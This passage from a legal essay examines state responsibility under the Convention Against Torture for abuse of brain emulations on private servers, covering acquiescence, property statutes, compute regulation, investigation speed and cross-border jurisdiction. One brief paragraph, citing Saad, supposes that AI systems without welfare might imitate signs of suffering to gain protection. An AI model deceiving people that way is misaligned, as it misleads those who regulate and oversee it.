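A minister who only expects that some operator will eventually be cruel has neither the awareness that the American definition requires nor the reasonable grounds for belief in paragraph 18 of General Comment No. 2. Bauer thinks that governments' awareness of widespread abuse is rarely in doubt, so the question is usually whether officials did their duty. That is fair for gang violence and domestic violence, which hospitals see and newspapers report, but in version C there may be no evidence outside the company.

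It is also unclear which official acquiesced. A parliament's omissions are attributed to the state, but Article 1 refers to "a public official". An individual member who votes against a bill, or does not think to propose one, normally breaches no legal duty. A minister who already has the power to license operators and refuses to use it is a more plausible candidate.

Judge Charleton's argument about culpability is stronger here than in *O'Keeffe*, because "acquiescence" suggests some acceptance of the abuse, while "subjected to" implies little about a state's attitude. Legislators who never considered emulations have not accepted any abuse of them, unlike those who hear credible testimony of torture and leave it legal, or who vote down an inquiry because they fear what it would find.

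Article 2 requires states to take legislative measures against torture. On Bauer's broad reading of "acts of torture", a state with no law against what the technician does is therefore in breach, regardless of what its officials knew. Gaer's narrower reading fits the text better, and on that reading a lack of regulation is probably not enough by itself to put the state in breach.

### A law that sides with the operator

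In version D the legislature has considered emulations and made them property. This need not leave them unprotected, since dogs are property in most countries and it is still a crime to torture one. The statute is dangerous if it lets owners treat their emulations however they like, or if the courts read it that way.

In *A v United Kingdom*, a stepfather had beaten a nine-year-old boy with a garden cane, more than once and with considerable force. Prosecutors charged him with assault, but English law allowed "reasonable chastisement" of a child, so they had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the beating went further than that. The jury acquitted him. In 1998 the European Court of Human Rights held unanimously that the United Kingdom had breached Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights because a law with this defence did not adequately protect children.

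The English defence at least required the beating to be reasonable. A statute that gave an operator an owner's full rights would have no such limit, so it would be even harder to defend under the European Convention. Under the Convention Against Torture, the state's responsibility would depend on what the legislators had in mind. They may have given no thought to pain if they only wanted to settle who inherits an emulation when a company's founder dies. But if they debated and rejected a ban on cruelty so that operators could discipline their workers, they consented to the abuse.

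Version D also involves courts that return escaped copies. The closest human case is that of Hadijatou Mani Koraou, who was sold into slavery in Niger at the age of twelve. Her master kept her as a "sadaka" or fifth wife, a slave taken in addition to the four wives a man may marry. Niger made slavery a crime in 2003. Anti-Slavery International (2008) reports that when she tried to gain her freedom and married a man of her own choice, she received a six-month sentence for bigamy and served two months. It adds that state authorities had at times been complicit in her master's efforts to keep her.

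In October 2008 the Court of Justice of the Economic Community of West African States ruled that Hadijatou Mani Koraou had been a slave for almost nine years. It held Niger responsible for the "inaction" of its administrative and judicial authorities, as quoted in Citizenship Rights in Africa Initiative's *Hadijatou Mani Koraou v. Republic of Niger*. The court ordered Niger to pay her 10 million CFA francs. This was about 15,000 euros, a fifth of what her lawyers had claimed, according to Dawn's *Woman wins slavery case against Niger* (2008).

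Niger's written law protected her, but the authorities failed to enforce it. In version D the written law favors the operator, which makes the state's position worse, because under international law a state cannot use its own statutes to excuse a breach. The comparison with slavery could also give the emulation an argument that does not depend on acquiescence. If an emulation is a person, a law that makes it property legalizes slavery. Even the United States accepts that the Covenant obliges states to prohibit slavery.

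A judge who orders the escaped copy returned may also bring the technician's later acts within Article 1. If the copy tells the court what the technician did to it and begs not to go back, the judge, a public official, knows about the abuse before it resumes. If she still sends the copy back, she has done more than fail to act. The Committee Against Torture already holds states responsible for transferring people into the custody of institutions known to torture.

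The judge could reply that the statute left her no choice, so she breached no legal responsibility to intervene. This defence works only if national law is the sole source of such responsibilities. Bauer argues that they can also come from international law, in which case the statute excuses neither her nor the state.

The case is harder when the court hears no evidence of pain, perhaps because the law treats the emulation as property and does not let it testify. In *Storck*, the police forcibly returned the young woman to the clinic after she escaped in March 1979. They did not check whether the clinic had any right to hold her, even though she plainly did not want to return, and this alone made Germany responsible for the rest of her detention. Flight is weaker evidence of torture than of unlawful detention, because people run away for many reasons. But a legislature that forbids judges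 to ask an escaped emulation why it left prevents them from learning whether it was fleeing torture.

The company might produce a contract that the human original signed before the scan. The Bremen Court of Appeal accepted a similar argument in Storck's case, holding that she had implicitly agreed to her treatment or that her father had made a contract for her benefit. The European judges called the first finding arbitrary because she had tried several times to escape, and said her father's contract could not authorise anyone to detain her against her will. An emulation might remember signing, which would make its contract more like Storck's supposed agreement than her father's contract. But its escape would be good evidence that it no longer agreed, and no contract can authorise torture.

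Finally, if the judge returns the copy, it will feel whatever the technician does to it next. She might miss this and think the return harms nobody, because the company is still running the original.

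## What a diligent state would have to do about private compute

To avoid both the missing law of version C and the one-sided statute of version D, a legislature would need rules for companies that host emulations. Treaties and judgments require it only in general terms to prevent abuse, investigate it, punish it and compensate the victims. Five measures seem to follow from what courts have expected of states in cases about clinics, schools and violent husbands, though no treaty body appears to have asked a state for any of them.

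### Five measures for companies that host emulations

Creating a criminal offence would be the least burdensome step. Article 4 of the Convention requires one for torture, and the European Court of Human Rights expects one for serious private violence. Legislators could copy Queensland's offence of intentionally inflicting severe pain and add that an emulation counts as a person. They should also cover managers who order the pain or knowingly let it continue, because otherwise a company could dismiss one technician and have another continue the abuse. Destroying records would need to be a separate offence, because an operator can delete the victim and the evidence with one command.

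Registration would help a state meet its duty under Article 2 to prevent torture. A register would show who runs emulations, on which machines and in how many copies, and the state could then attach conditions to licences. Saad's *Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban* suggests tiered licences. The more likely it is that an AI system matters morally, the more its developer would have to do, such as preserving its files and interviewing it about its welfare. For emulations, the tiers could depend on how many copies a company runs, how fast it runs them and how isolated they are. After *Storck*, the state would also have to inspect licensed companies regularly.

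Inspectors are likely to find the grounds for suspicion that paragraph 18 of General Comment No. 2 requires for state responsibility, so a government trying to avoid responsibility might prefer not to inspect at all. That choice would protect it less under the European test of what the authorities *ought* to have known.

Article 13 gives victims a right to complain. A complaints channel that the operator cannot close would be the hardest of the five measures to build, because the operator controls everything an emulation perceives and could hide the complaints office or show the emulation a fake one. It would be safer for the state to make every registered emulation talk to an outside examiner at fixed intervals, and to send an inspector if an emulation fails to appear. The examiner would have to choose which copy to interview, since the operator would otherwise present a well-treated one.

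Even then, a cheerful answer would prove little, because companies could make superficial changes that cause digital minds to seem happy without making them any happier, as Saad warns in *Ten arguments for digital minds governance*. As a partial safeguard against tampering, Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting an earlier saved state of a mind approve or veto later changes after seeing their effects. Employees would need a separate channel with protection from reprisals, because the person who talks in version B is an employee.

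To carry out the investigation that Article 12 requires, police would also need the power to secure a running system. If they unplug the server, they may erase everything the emulation has experienced since its last save, including its memory of the assault. If there is no save, they may kill it. So they need the power to order a pause and take a sealed copy, and experts who can do this themselves if the company refuses. They also need somewhere safe to run the victim afterwards. Sending it back to the company would repeat what the German police did to Waltraud Storck, and leaving it paused in an evidence room permanently would be little better than deleting it.

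Finally, Article 14 requires compensation and rehabilitation. An emulation that the law treats as property cannot own money, so a trustee would have to hold the compensation until the law changed. It may also be unclear whom to pay. Suppose the company deletes the copy that the technician hurt and restores one from the week before. The restored copy never felt the pain. But when torture kills a victim, Article 14 gives compensation to the victim's dependants, and a court might treat the restored copy as the nearest equivalent to a dependant. Saad proposes making developers liable for mistreatment and requiring them to carry insurance. The insurance would leave some money for victims if the company collapsed, and the insurer would have a reason to check on the technicians.

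### What governments already control

Under *Osman*, states have to take only reasonable measures within their powers, so their duty depends partly on how much power they have over computing. They have more than they did a few years ago, though they acquired it for other purposes.

One example is an American rule on remote access to supercomputing, which took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers US export controls, had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, data centres could therefore give customers remote access to chips that would have required a licence to ship to them. BIS (2026) describes the new rule as a way to stop companies from using data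 centres in third countries to get round the restrictions.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a US rule on remote access to advanced chips. A supplier needs a licence to send these chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. The threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, about that of 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centres that share work as a single system count together, and the rule also applies if someone later puts the chips to a restricted use. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

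Governments have been slower to make cloud companies find out who their customers are. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers, much as banks do. According to the law firm Blank Rome, providers would also have had to report foreigners who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks, and the department could have cut off certain customers. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the proposal as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025.

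i2Coalition (2024), a group of internet infrastructure companies, objected that the proposal's definition of the services covered had no "coherent and rational scope" and that the proposal ignored the fact that providers may have little access to customer information. The group wanted the department to promote industry programmes against abuse first.

Customer checks have since become compulsory in at least one narrow area. The law firm Baker McKenzie reports that since January 2026, exporters who want case-by-case review of certain chip sales to China have had to certify that they have customer checks and safeguards on remote access. In June 2026, two members of Congress introduced a milder bill that would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

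The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, deals more with what the computers do. A company must notify the European Commission if it trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model. But the Act protects people from AI systems and does not protect the systems themselves. An emulation also comes mainly from a scan, so its maker might never reach the training threshold. It is also unclear whether a copied brain would be an "AI system" under the Act.

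An emulation's lawyer could use these rules. If a government can require suppliers to know whether a data centre abroad serves a company with a Chinese parent, it can require a company at home to declare that it runs emulations. American officials had treated cloud computing as outside their export rules since 2009, and an agency changed that without a new statute. The provisions on linked data centres and later changes of use would also suit an emulation law, since an operator might split its emulations between sites or run them on machines it had licensed for something else.

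The government's best reply is that enforcing the export rule requires knowing only who the customer is and where the chips go, while an inspector looking for emulations would have to know what the chips are computing. The United States also has leverage that most governments lack, because other countries depend on chips it controls. Since *Osman* allows the authorities to set priorities, a government may spend more on checking a military rival's access to chips than on checking for emulations.

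This reply is weak unless the operator is secretive. A company that advertises the work of 10,000 emulations has disclosed what its servers run, so the state needs only the power to regulate it, and governments plainly have that power over data centres. If a company hides its emulations among ordinary customers, existing rules might give the authorities its name and address but no reason to inspect it.

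### A prompt investigation at 100 times human speed

Article 12 requires a "prompt" investigation but does not set a deadline. Bostrom and Shulman hold that subjective time is proportional to the speed of computation, so an emulation running at 100 times human speed would experience 100 days for each day outside.

Suppose an employee reports the technician and the police take 30 days to reach the server. At 100 times human speed, the emulation will have lived through 3,000 days by then, or about eight years. If the technician hurt it throughout, it will have suffered for as long as some people spend in prison for serious violence.

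| Time outside the server | Time for the emulation at 100 times human speed |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | About 4 days |
| 1 day | 100 days |
| 30 days | 3,000 days, about 8 years |
| 90 days, as in the US chip rule | 9,000 days, about 25 years |

An emulation can also run slower than a brain. The computer model of the cerebellum that Bradley and Saad mention ran about 600 times slower than a real cerebellum, and at that speed a month would feel like 72 minutes to an emulated person. The police would still have to act quickly, because the operator could delete the evidence at normal speed.

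If promptness depended only on the calendar, an operator could inflict years of pain during an ordinary police delay by speeding up the emulation. Measuring it only by the time the victim experienced would impose an impossible burden, which *Osman* does not allow, because even officers who arrived within the hour would be four days late by that measure and every police force would be in breach.

A state can mostly reconcile the two by separating stopping the abuse from investigating it. A paused emulation experiences nothing, so if a judge can order a pause within hours, the police can spend weeks on logs and interviews without adding to its suffering. For a fast emulation, "prompt" should therefore mean that the authorities seek such an order the same day, at least when the report is credible, and that ordinary standards apply to the rest of the investigation. A state that could have ordered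 a pause but waited 30 days would find it very hard to excuse the eight years the emulation experienced in that time.

A pause has drawbacks too. The company loses business, which a competitor could exploit by filing false reports. The emulation loses contact with friends and colleagues, who carry on without it. If the report is about one victim, a judge could instead order the company to run that emulation at human speed. It could then talk to investigators, and it would experience a 30-day delay as 30 days. But if the company secretly disobeyed, the emulation would still be in danger, so slowing it down makes sense only when the authorities can check its speed and keep the technician away from it.

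Gizmodo, reporting on a talk by Sandberg, raises the question of "time-rate rights", such as a right to live in real time so as to interact properly with the outside world. Legislators could turn this into a general safeguard by allowing faster speeds only where the authorities have a tested way to stop the machine. Companies would object strongly, because an emulation that does a year's work in four days is worth far more than one that takes a year.

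### Encrypted servers and home machines

A cloud company may rent out machines whose contents its customers encrypt, so it cannot tell whether it is hosting payroll software or an emulated person. Banning such encryption would be a poor solution, because emulations badly need it to protect them from theft. Bostrom and Shulman point out that pirating a digital mind can be tantamount to kidnapping. A more promising rule would let licensed operators encrypt whatever they liked if they kept a way in for inspectors. This would work for honest companies but would miss secret operators, who would not apply for a licence.

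Bostrom and Shulman go further than any court has. They argue that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can house digital minds, including by monitoring privately owned computers, and that digital minds may need something like child-protection services. To limit the intrusion, they imagine using a digital mind as the inspector. It would have full access to a machine, report any crime and discard its memories of everything else. If its source code were open, the owner could verify how it worked.

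This would deal with much of the worry about privacy, since no human would read the owner's letters, but the state would still be searching every computer in the country, even if nobody remembered what was found. The inspector would also have to run somewhere, and if it ran on the operator's hardware, the operator might deceive it as easily as they deceive the emulations. Someone would also have to decide which crimes the inspector reports, and a government could extend the list from torture to tax evasion or dissent.

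The case for routine inspection is much stronger for a data centre than for a home. Inspectors already visit restaurant kitchens and factories without suspecting anyone of a crime, and a company that accepts a licence can expect the same. Police in most democracies need a specific suspicion, and usually a warrant, to search a home. The judges in *Opuz* and *Volodina* required states to respond seriously once somebody had complained of domestic violence. They did not ask states to search homes at random, although they knew that such violence happens out of sight.

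If a hobbyist runs one stolen copy in a spare room, a diligent state probably only has to criminalize the abuse, follow up tips and apply for a warrant when it has grounds. It could also act earlier by requiring scanning clinics and licensed companies to secure their files and report thefts at once. If investigators traced a stolen file to an address, they would have good grounds for a search. Some victims would still not be found, but under *Kurt* the state's duty is one of means, so that alone would not put it in breach.

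### The case against a central protector

Most of these measures give a public authority great power over emulations. For example, officials could use a switch meant for pausing victims to pause dissidents. Chomanski argues that people who worry about operators should worry about officials for the same reasons.

Chomanski imagines a genie who offers to let a frozen embryo grow into a child, but will implant a device that lets a man called Balthasar change the child's personality, or kill the child, at the press of a button. The offer would be acceptable if everyone in Balthasar's world always did what justice required, but not if everyone there enjoyed cruelty. No regulator could make it safe in that case, because cruel people would run the regulator too. Real people are in between, mostly self-interested and often ignorant. Chomanski concludes that creating emulations is acceptable only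 under institutions that make it in the interest of both scientists and officials to protect them.

On his account, the usual institutions do badly by this standard:

- Licensing invites capture. Where money or prestige depends on being allowed to create emulations, interest groups will try to control the licensing body. He borrows this point from Christopher Freiman's objection to licensing parents.
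- Child-protection services are the closest existing model for monitoring. Several studies found that mandatory reporting and official investigations had no effect on children's wellbeing, and there are anecdotes of agents abusing their position. Emulations might fare worse, because parents usually love their children and operators have no such bond.
- Ethics boards review research on human subjects. Some scholars are very critical of their record, and others say there are no workable criteria for judging how well they protect anyone.
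- Democratic oversight relies on voters to notice and contest bad policy. Most voters know little about policy that affects themselves, and may care even less about emulations.

Chomanski would rather let emulations choose who protects them. If they can earn money, they can pay agencies to protect them and switch if an agency does badly. The agencies would have a commercial reason to look for mistreated emulations, because each one is a potential customer. They might track energy use to find secret laboratories. He also suggests letting emulations choose their citizenship, so that governments would compete to treat them well in return for taxes.

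The obvious objection to relying on private protection agencies is that the emulation in the server case cannot pay for one. The company keeps the money from its work, controls its messages and decides whether anyone may move its file to another machine. Competition protects customers who can leave, but the worst abuse happens to people who can't. A protection agency with no public powers could ask the company to pay wages and release the file, but could not force it to. If the state gave agencies the power to enter data centres, they would be exercising governmental authority, and under Article 5 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility the state would be responsible for how they used it.

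A large operator might also capture an agency, since it could pay the agency far more than its emulations could. An agency that hosted its own customers would have the same control over them as the operator had.

His evidence is weaker than it looks. Even if a study finds no average benefit from investigating families, children might be less safe if nobody could investigate, because the threat of an investigation may deter some parents. If nobody knows how to measure whether ethics boards work, that isn't evidence for or against them. There is no evidence on protection agencies for emulations.

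Chomanski admits that his proposals are schematic. He does not know how to prevent a race to the bottom, in which governments attract laboratories by narrowing the definition of abuse. He also accepts that the market would not help emulated animals, because they cannot sign contracts. He proposes letting other people sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. He notes that these people would then profit from abuse, and suggests that liability insurers might limit that temptation.

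Human rights law would not let a state leave the protection of emulations entirely to the market. Ireland remained responsible for protecting pupils in church-run schools, and a government that relied on protection agencies would still have to make sure that somebody detected abuse and reported it to a public body. But Chomanski is right about the danger of a single protector, especially in version A, where the state imprisons the emulations, and in version D, where its courts return the ones that escape. His proposal to let others sue would work well here, because if charities and relatives could bring cases for human emulations too, a captured regulator could not block a complaint by ignoring it.

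### Ownership of the hardware

Sandberg argued for strict privacy rules. He also wanted emulated people to own the computers they run on, or to have the law protect those computers for them, because he saw the machines as a kind of body. He added that encryption or tamper-resistant hardware might help. Chomanski replies that the people who enforced these rights would be as fallible as everyone else.

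Letting an emulation own the machine it runs on would have a practical advantage. Police officers understand complaints about property, even if a complaint about pain in a computer baffles them. A technician who tampered with the machine would be tampering with the victim's property, and the company could not tell the police that it was an internal matter. The emulation could also hold its own encryption keys, which would make it much harder for anyone to alter its mind without permission.

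Giving emulations ownership of their hardware is difficult because 10,000 emulations on a company's servers do not have a machine each. Software may move them between processors many times a day, so an emulation could own only a share of the system, or a right to a certain amount of computing. It would also need money for electricity and repairs, and might have to mortgage the hardware it runs on to pay for them. If someone copied it, the copy might own half the hardware or none. Sandberg's alternative, legal protection, avoids some of these problems. A law could treat the emulation as a tenant whom the owner of the processors may not evict, copy or alter without its consent. But Bostrom and Shulman warn that consent is not a reliable safeguard if someone can engineer it, so a court would have to ask how the company got it.

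### Preventing, protecting and integrating

In *Three kinds of digital minds governance*, Saad sorts policies by aim. Preventive policies try to stop anyone from creating digital minds, protective ones guard the basic interests of those that exist, and integrative ones bring them into society with rights to make contracts, own property or vote. The five measures for host companies are mainly protective, while ownership of hardware and choice of citizenship are integrative.

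The Convention Against Torture requires states to protect emulations, within the limits set by the public-official requirement. It does not require states to integrate emulations into society, although a state can hardly give a victim an enforceable right to compensation if the law does not let the victim own money. It also does not require states to stop people from creating emulations, though doing so would reduce the number of potential victims.

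Saad expects problems with protective rules. They would cost developers money, so some would move abroad and others would hide the signs that their systems can suffer. AI systems without welfare might imitate those signs to gain protection. A register of which brain each emulation came from would help identify imitators, but a copy that escaped from an illegal server would have no record to prove its origin.

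In *Ten arguments for digital minds governance*, Saad points out that digital minds would be cheap to copy but possibly expensive to protect, so there could soon be more of them than a state can look after. A government might then argue that it had too few inspectors to do more. That argument is reasonable if the population grew through illegal copying, but much less so if the government licensed companies to make unlimited copies.

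Saad thinks a preventive approach is more promising than the others in the near term, ideally with some protective measures alongside it. He argues prevention need not involve a ban, since governments could use taxes, licences and compulsory evaluations to steer developers away from creating digital minds.

Licensing may work better for emulations than for other digital minds. An AI company might unknowingly create a mind that can suffer, but emulating a particular person requires first scanning a brain in great detail, which takes specialised equipment and a lot of money. A state could license the few laboratories able to attempt this before any of them succeeded. If a usable scan leaked, however, licensing the laboratories would do little to stop people from running it.

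## Which state answers for a server used across borders

Suppose that in version E of the server case, the server is in Iceland, the company's head office is in Toronto, and a firm in Madrid buys the emulations' work. Iceland, Canada and Spain have all joined the Convention.

Article 2 obliges each state to prevent torture "in any territory under its jurisdiction". A state has jurisdiction here when it has enough authority or control over a place or a person to owe duties there. Jurisdiction does not make the state responsible for everything that happens there. Iceland, for example, may have jurisdiction over the server and still have done all that a diligent state should to prevent torture on it.

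### What counts as a state's territory

In paragraph 16 of General Comment No. 2, the Committee Against Torture interprets "territory" to include every area where a state has effective control, in law or in fact, "directly or indirectly, in whole or in part". Its examples include ships and aircraft registered in the state, embassies, military bases and land under occupation. Under paragraph 7, the word also covers "facilities", and the state must protect both citizens and foreigners there.

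Paragraph 16 extends to detainees under a state's control. If the prison service in version A rented a server abroad, the state would still control its prisoners, so it could not escape the Convention by storing them in another country.

The Committee against Torture's *General comment No. 4 (2017) on the implementation of article 3* contains a similar list for the ban on sending people into danger of torture. Paragraph 10 applies the ban in any territory under a state's jurisdiction, in any area under its "control or authority", and on ships and aircraft registered in that state.

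The United States reads the Convention more narrowly. According to the Committee against Torture's *Concluding observations on the combined third to fifth periodic reports* (2014), the US government accepted that its duties apply in "all places that the State party controls as a governmental authority", including the naval base at Guantánamo Bay and US-registered ships and aircraft. The Committee replied by quoting paragraph 16. The two readings could differ on a data centre guarded by a state's army in a country that state does not govern, but both cover an ordinary data centre in a state's own territory.

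### Iceland, where the server stands

The processors that produce the emulation's experiences are in Iceland, where the police can enter the building and pause the emulation. If an emulation is a person at all, Iceland is therefore the most natural place to say this one is located, even though it has no body there and may believe that it lives in Paris.

The Icelandic government might answer that the emulation is only foreign data on a rented machine. The closest case is *Wieder and Guarnieri v the United Kingdom* (2023), in which the European Court of Human Rights considered the British intelligence agencies' bulk interception of communications. Joshua Wieder lived in the United States and Claudio Guarnieri in Germany. The British tribunal that hears complaints about surveillance had refused to examine theirs because they were outside the country. Britain argued before the European Court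 that they were outside British jurisdiction.

The judges disagreed and compared the surveillance to a search of a home while its owner is abroad, which interferes with the owner's rights where the home is. The agencies intercepted, searched and used the communications in Britain, so the interference with the applicants' privacy took place there. Strasbourg Observers (2023) welcomed the clarification but called the reasoning "laconic and largely undertheorised".

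Iceland would have a weaker argument than Britain had, because an emulation on an Icelandic server isn't anywhere else. Wieder and Guarnieri were living people with homes in other countries, so Britain could at least argue that any injury to them happened elsewhere. However, British officials carried out the searches in *Wieder*, and the case concerned privacy. The judgment answers the objection that the victim is only data, but it does not establish how much Iceland must do about a private company.

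A company could also split one emulation between Iceland and Norway, with each country's machines computing half of the brain. Each half might feel nothing on its own, so each government could blame the other. But either government could end the emulation's pain by pausing the half computed in its territory, so it would make sense to treat both as having jurisdiction.

Even when jurisdiction is clear, the public-official requirement must still be met, and Icelandic officials may not know about the abuse. But Article 1 refers to "a public official" without specifying which state's, and in deportation cases the official is usually foreign. Suppose the employee reports the technician to the Toronto police and an officer ignores the report. The officer's acquiescence could make the abuse torture under Article 1, even though it happens in Iceland. Iceland would not breach the Convention merely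 by being unaware of the abuse, but once it found out, it would have to investigate an act of torture on its own territory.

Whether the Toronto officer acquiesced depends partly on whether Canadian police have any duty concerning a server in Iceland.

### Canada, where the company is based

The answer is fairly easy if the technician types the command in Toronto and the emulation feels the pain in Iceland. Many countries treat a crime that crosses a border as committed on both sides of it, and Article 2 applies according to where "acts of torture" take place, not where the victim is. Canada would therefore have much to do on its own soil, such as questioning the technician and seizing his computer. The same applies to managers who order the pain from head office.

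The European Convention on Human Rights would fit this situation less well because it protects "everyone within" a state's jurisdiction, so its protection depends on whether the victim is within that jurisdiction. Canada is not a party to it, but the problem would arise for a company based in Dublin or Berlin.

If the technician is a Canadian citizen who works in Iceland, Article 5 of the Convention requires Canada to be able to prosecute him for torture. The Committee Against Torture says that its broad reading of "territory" reinforces this rule. But the rule gives little support to that reading, because a duty to try a citizen for what he did abroad is much narrower than a duty to prevent it, and the drafters would hardly have needed a separate rule for citizens if "territory" already covered them everywhere.

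Canada's responsibility is hardest to establish when everyone who works on the server is an Icelander in Iceland, and the company's only links to Canada are its registration and its board. In that case, the emulation's lawyer would turn to General Comment No. 24 (2017) of the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which monitors a separate treaty covering rights such as health, housing and fair conditions of work. In the comment, the committee says that states must take steps to prevent and redress abuses abroad by businesses they can control, especially when victims have no effective remedy in the courts of the country where the harm occurs.

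This would suit an emulation that works without pay and has no access to an Icelandic court. The covenant has an article on just and favourable conditions of work, so the lawyer might not have to prove torture.

The commentary to the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights, by contrast, says that human rights law generally neither requires states to regulate what their companies do abroad nor forbids them to. The principles date from 2011, six years before General Comment No. 24, and the law has arguably moved on since then, though many governments would resist a duty to police every foreign subsidiary.

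The wording of the treaties also makes it difficult to transfer the duty. The covenant on economic and social rights does not limit its general obligation to a state's territory or jurisdiction, and it mentions international cooperation, but Article 2 of the Convention Against Torture expressly covers only territory under a state's jurisdiction. Canada could accept General Comment No. 24 and still deny that a head office in Toronto turns a building in Iceland into such territory. Canada would seem to be right, at least while nobody in Canada takes part in the abuse.

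Compensation may be different, because Article 14 does not mention territory. The Committee Against Torture said in 2012 that the article is not limited to victims harmed in the state's own territory. An Ontario court took the opposite view in 2004, when it refused to let a torture survivor sue Iran. Iran could also rely on state immunity. A private company does not have that immunity, so an emulation's claim against a company in Toronto would face one fewer obstacle.

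### Spain, where the customer is

If the firm in Madrid only orders invoices and pays for them, Spain has almost no connection with the abuse. Spanish police do not control the server or the technician, and a purchase gives them no reason to suspect torture.

The position is different if the customer writes that the company should hurt any worker that falls behind. The customer has then helped to cause the abuse from Spanish territory, which may be complicity under Article 4. The customer is still not a public official, but if the Spanish police see the message and ignore it, their inaction may be acquiescence in the part of the offence that takes place in Madrid. The police would have to stop the customer from sending more instructions and warn Iceland, but they could not be expected to raid a data centre in another country.

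If the customer is Spain's tax office and one of its officials gives the order, the official has instigated torture. Article 8 of the International Law Commission's articles attributes the technician's act to the state, as it does with the detective who has a technician hurt a copy of a suspect. The distance to Iceland should not matter under the Convention, because the official acts for Spain in Spain, where the state can prevent its staff from ordering torture.

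The European Court of Human Rights might find this harder. It accepts that a state can have jurisdiction over a person abroad whom its agents hold in their physical power. It has also accepted jurisdiction over specific acts of violence by agents abroad, such as killing a particular person, when these involve "an element of proximity". A tax official with remote access to the server could have more power over the emulation than a guard has over a prisoner, even from 3,000 kilometres away.

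The judges would have to decide whether a state can have physical power over someone without being physically close. They have justified their rule by saying that a state must not be able to commit abuses abroad that it could not commit at home. That reasoning fits remote torture well, so they would probably apply the rule to it.

### Capacity to influence and control over a person

A lawyer who wanted all three states to act could argue for a test of influence instead of control. The best authority for this is the International Court of Justice's 2007 judgment in the *Bosnian Genocide* case, about the massacre of Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica in July 1995.

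The judges found that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide, but that Serbia had not committed it or been an accomplice. Serbia had given those forces a lot of money and military support, but nobody had proved that its leaders knew of the plan to kill the men when they provided that support. Yet the leaders could hardly have been unaware of the serious risk, and their government had more influence over the killers than any other. Serbia did nothing to stop the massacre and so breached its duty to prevent genocide.

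The duty depends on a state's "capacity to influence effectively" the people who are committing genocide or are likely to. The judges considered the state's distance from the events and the strength of its political and other links with the perpetrators. A state need only use the means reasonably available to it, within the limits of international law. It cannot excuse itself by proving that its efforts would have failed, because several states acting together might have succeeded.

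In version E this test would cover Canada, which could threaten the directors with prison, and perhaps Spain, which could tell the customer to cancel its contract. The test would also give governments some reason to cooperate, since none could argue that its own contribution would have been too small.

The main objection comes from the judgment itself. The judges listed Article 2 of the Convention Against Torture among several treaty duties of prevention, said that the content of such duties depends on each treaty's wording, and declined to set one rule for all of them. The Genocide Convention's duty to prevent genocide doesn't mention territory, but the sentence that creates the duty in the Convention Against Torture includes a territorial limit, and anyone applying that treaty has to apply the limit too.

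A test of influence could also spread responsibility very widely. The United States controls exports of advanced chips, so it might have duties toward every emulation whose operator depends on them. Emulations might welcome that, but few governments agreed to it when they joined a treaty that refers to territory under their jurisdiction.

The European Court of Human Rights rejected a similar expansion in *Duarte Agostinho and Others v Portugal and 32 Others* (2024). Six young people living in Portugal complained that many European states were doing too little about climate change. The court accepted that governments ultimately control emissions from their territories and that these emissions contribute to harm abroad, but it held that only Portugal had jurisdiction over the applicants. Their complaint against Portugal also failed, because they had not tried the Portuguese courts first.

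The applicants had proposed that a state should have jurisdiction when it controls people's "Convention interests", meaning the things their rights protect. The judges replied that the state must control the person, because otherwise states would owe duties to people "practically anywhere in the world" and nobody could predict where those duties ended. A government's power to take a decision that would help someone abroad is not enough either. In an earlier case about French families in Syrian camps, the court had held that France's ability to bring its citizens home did not give it jurisdiction over their ill-treatment there. An emulation would therefore gain little from having been copied from a Canadian or Spanish citizen.

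Version E is a better case for jurisdiction than climate change in one respect, which is that the harm is easier to trace. One company hurts one emulation through a connection that leaves records, whereas emissions from thousands of sources mix in the atmosphere before they harm people. The worry about unlimited duties is weaker when the state can identify both the abuser and the victim. Some other bodies already base jurisdiction on control over the source of harm. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights did so in a 2017 advisory opinion on the environment, as did the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child in a 2021 climate complaint. The judges in *Duarte Agostinho* knew of both but were not persuaded to do the same.

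They also saw no gap in protection, since each state answers for its own share of a wrong. This is reassuring if Iceland has decent laws and police who enforce them, but much less so if the company moves its servers to a country that has joined none of these treaties. On the European approach, the emulation would then be outside every state's jurisdiction unless someone in a member state sent the commands.

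### Moving or copying the victim

An operator can move an emulation to another country with only a fast connection, without the vehicles and false papers that human traffickers need to move a victim. If the Icelandic police opened an investigation on Monday, the operator could send the emulation to a server in Canada that night and delete the copy in Iceland.

Iceland must still investigate the earlier abuse and the deletion, because both happened on its territory. If its police had received the report a month before and ignored it, Iceland is still responsible for that breach after the transfer. But Iceland can no longer protect the emulation directly. Canada now has jurisdiction over it, and Canadian officials may not know that it exists.

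In *Güzelyurtlu and Others v Cyprus and Turkey* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights held that states may have to cooperate with each other to investigate a killing effectively. Gunmen had killed three members of a family in the part of Cyprus that its government controls, and the suspects had gone to the Turkish-controlled north. Authorities on both sides opened investigations, but neither would hand over what the other needed. The court found that Turkey had breached its duty to cooperate by not giving a reasoned reply to Cyprus's extradition requests. It also found that the authorities in the north had created a link with the victims' relatives by opening their own investigation, which helped bring the case within Turkey's jurisdiction.

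Article 9 of the Convention Against Torture requires states to give each other the greatest measure of assistance in criminal proceedings over torture. Requests for this assistance are often slow. If one took six months, an emulation running at 100 times human speed would wait the equivalent of 50 years. Iceland would do better to telephone Toronto the same night to ask for a pause, and send the formal request for evidence later.

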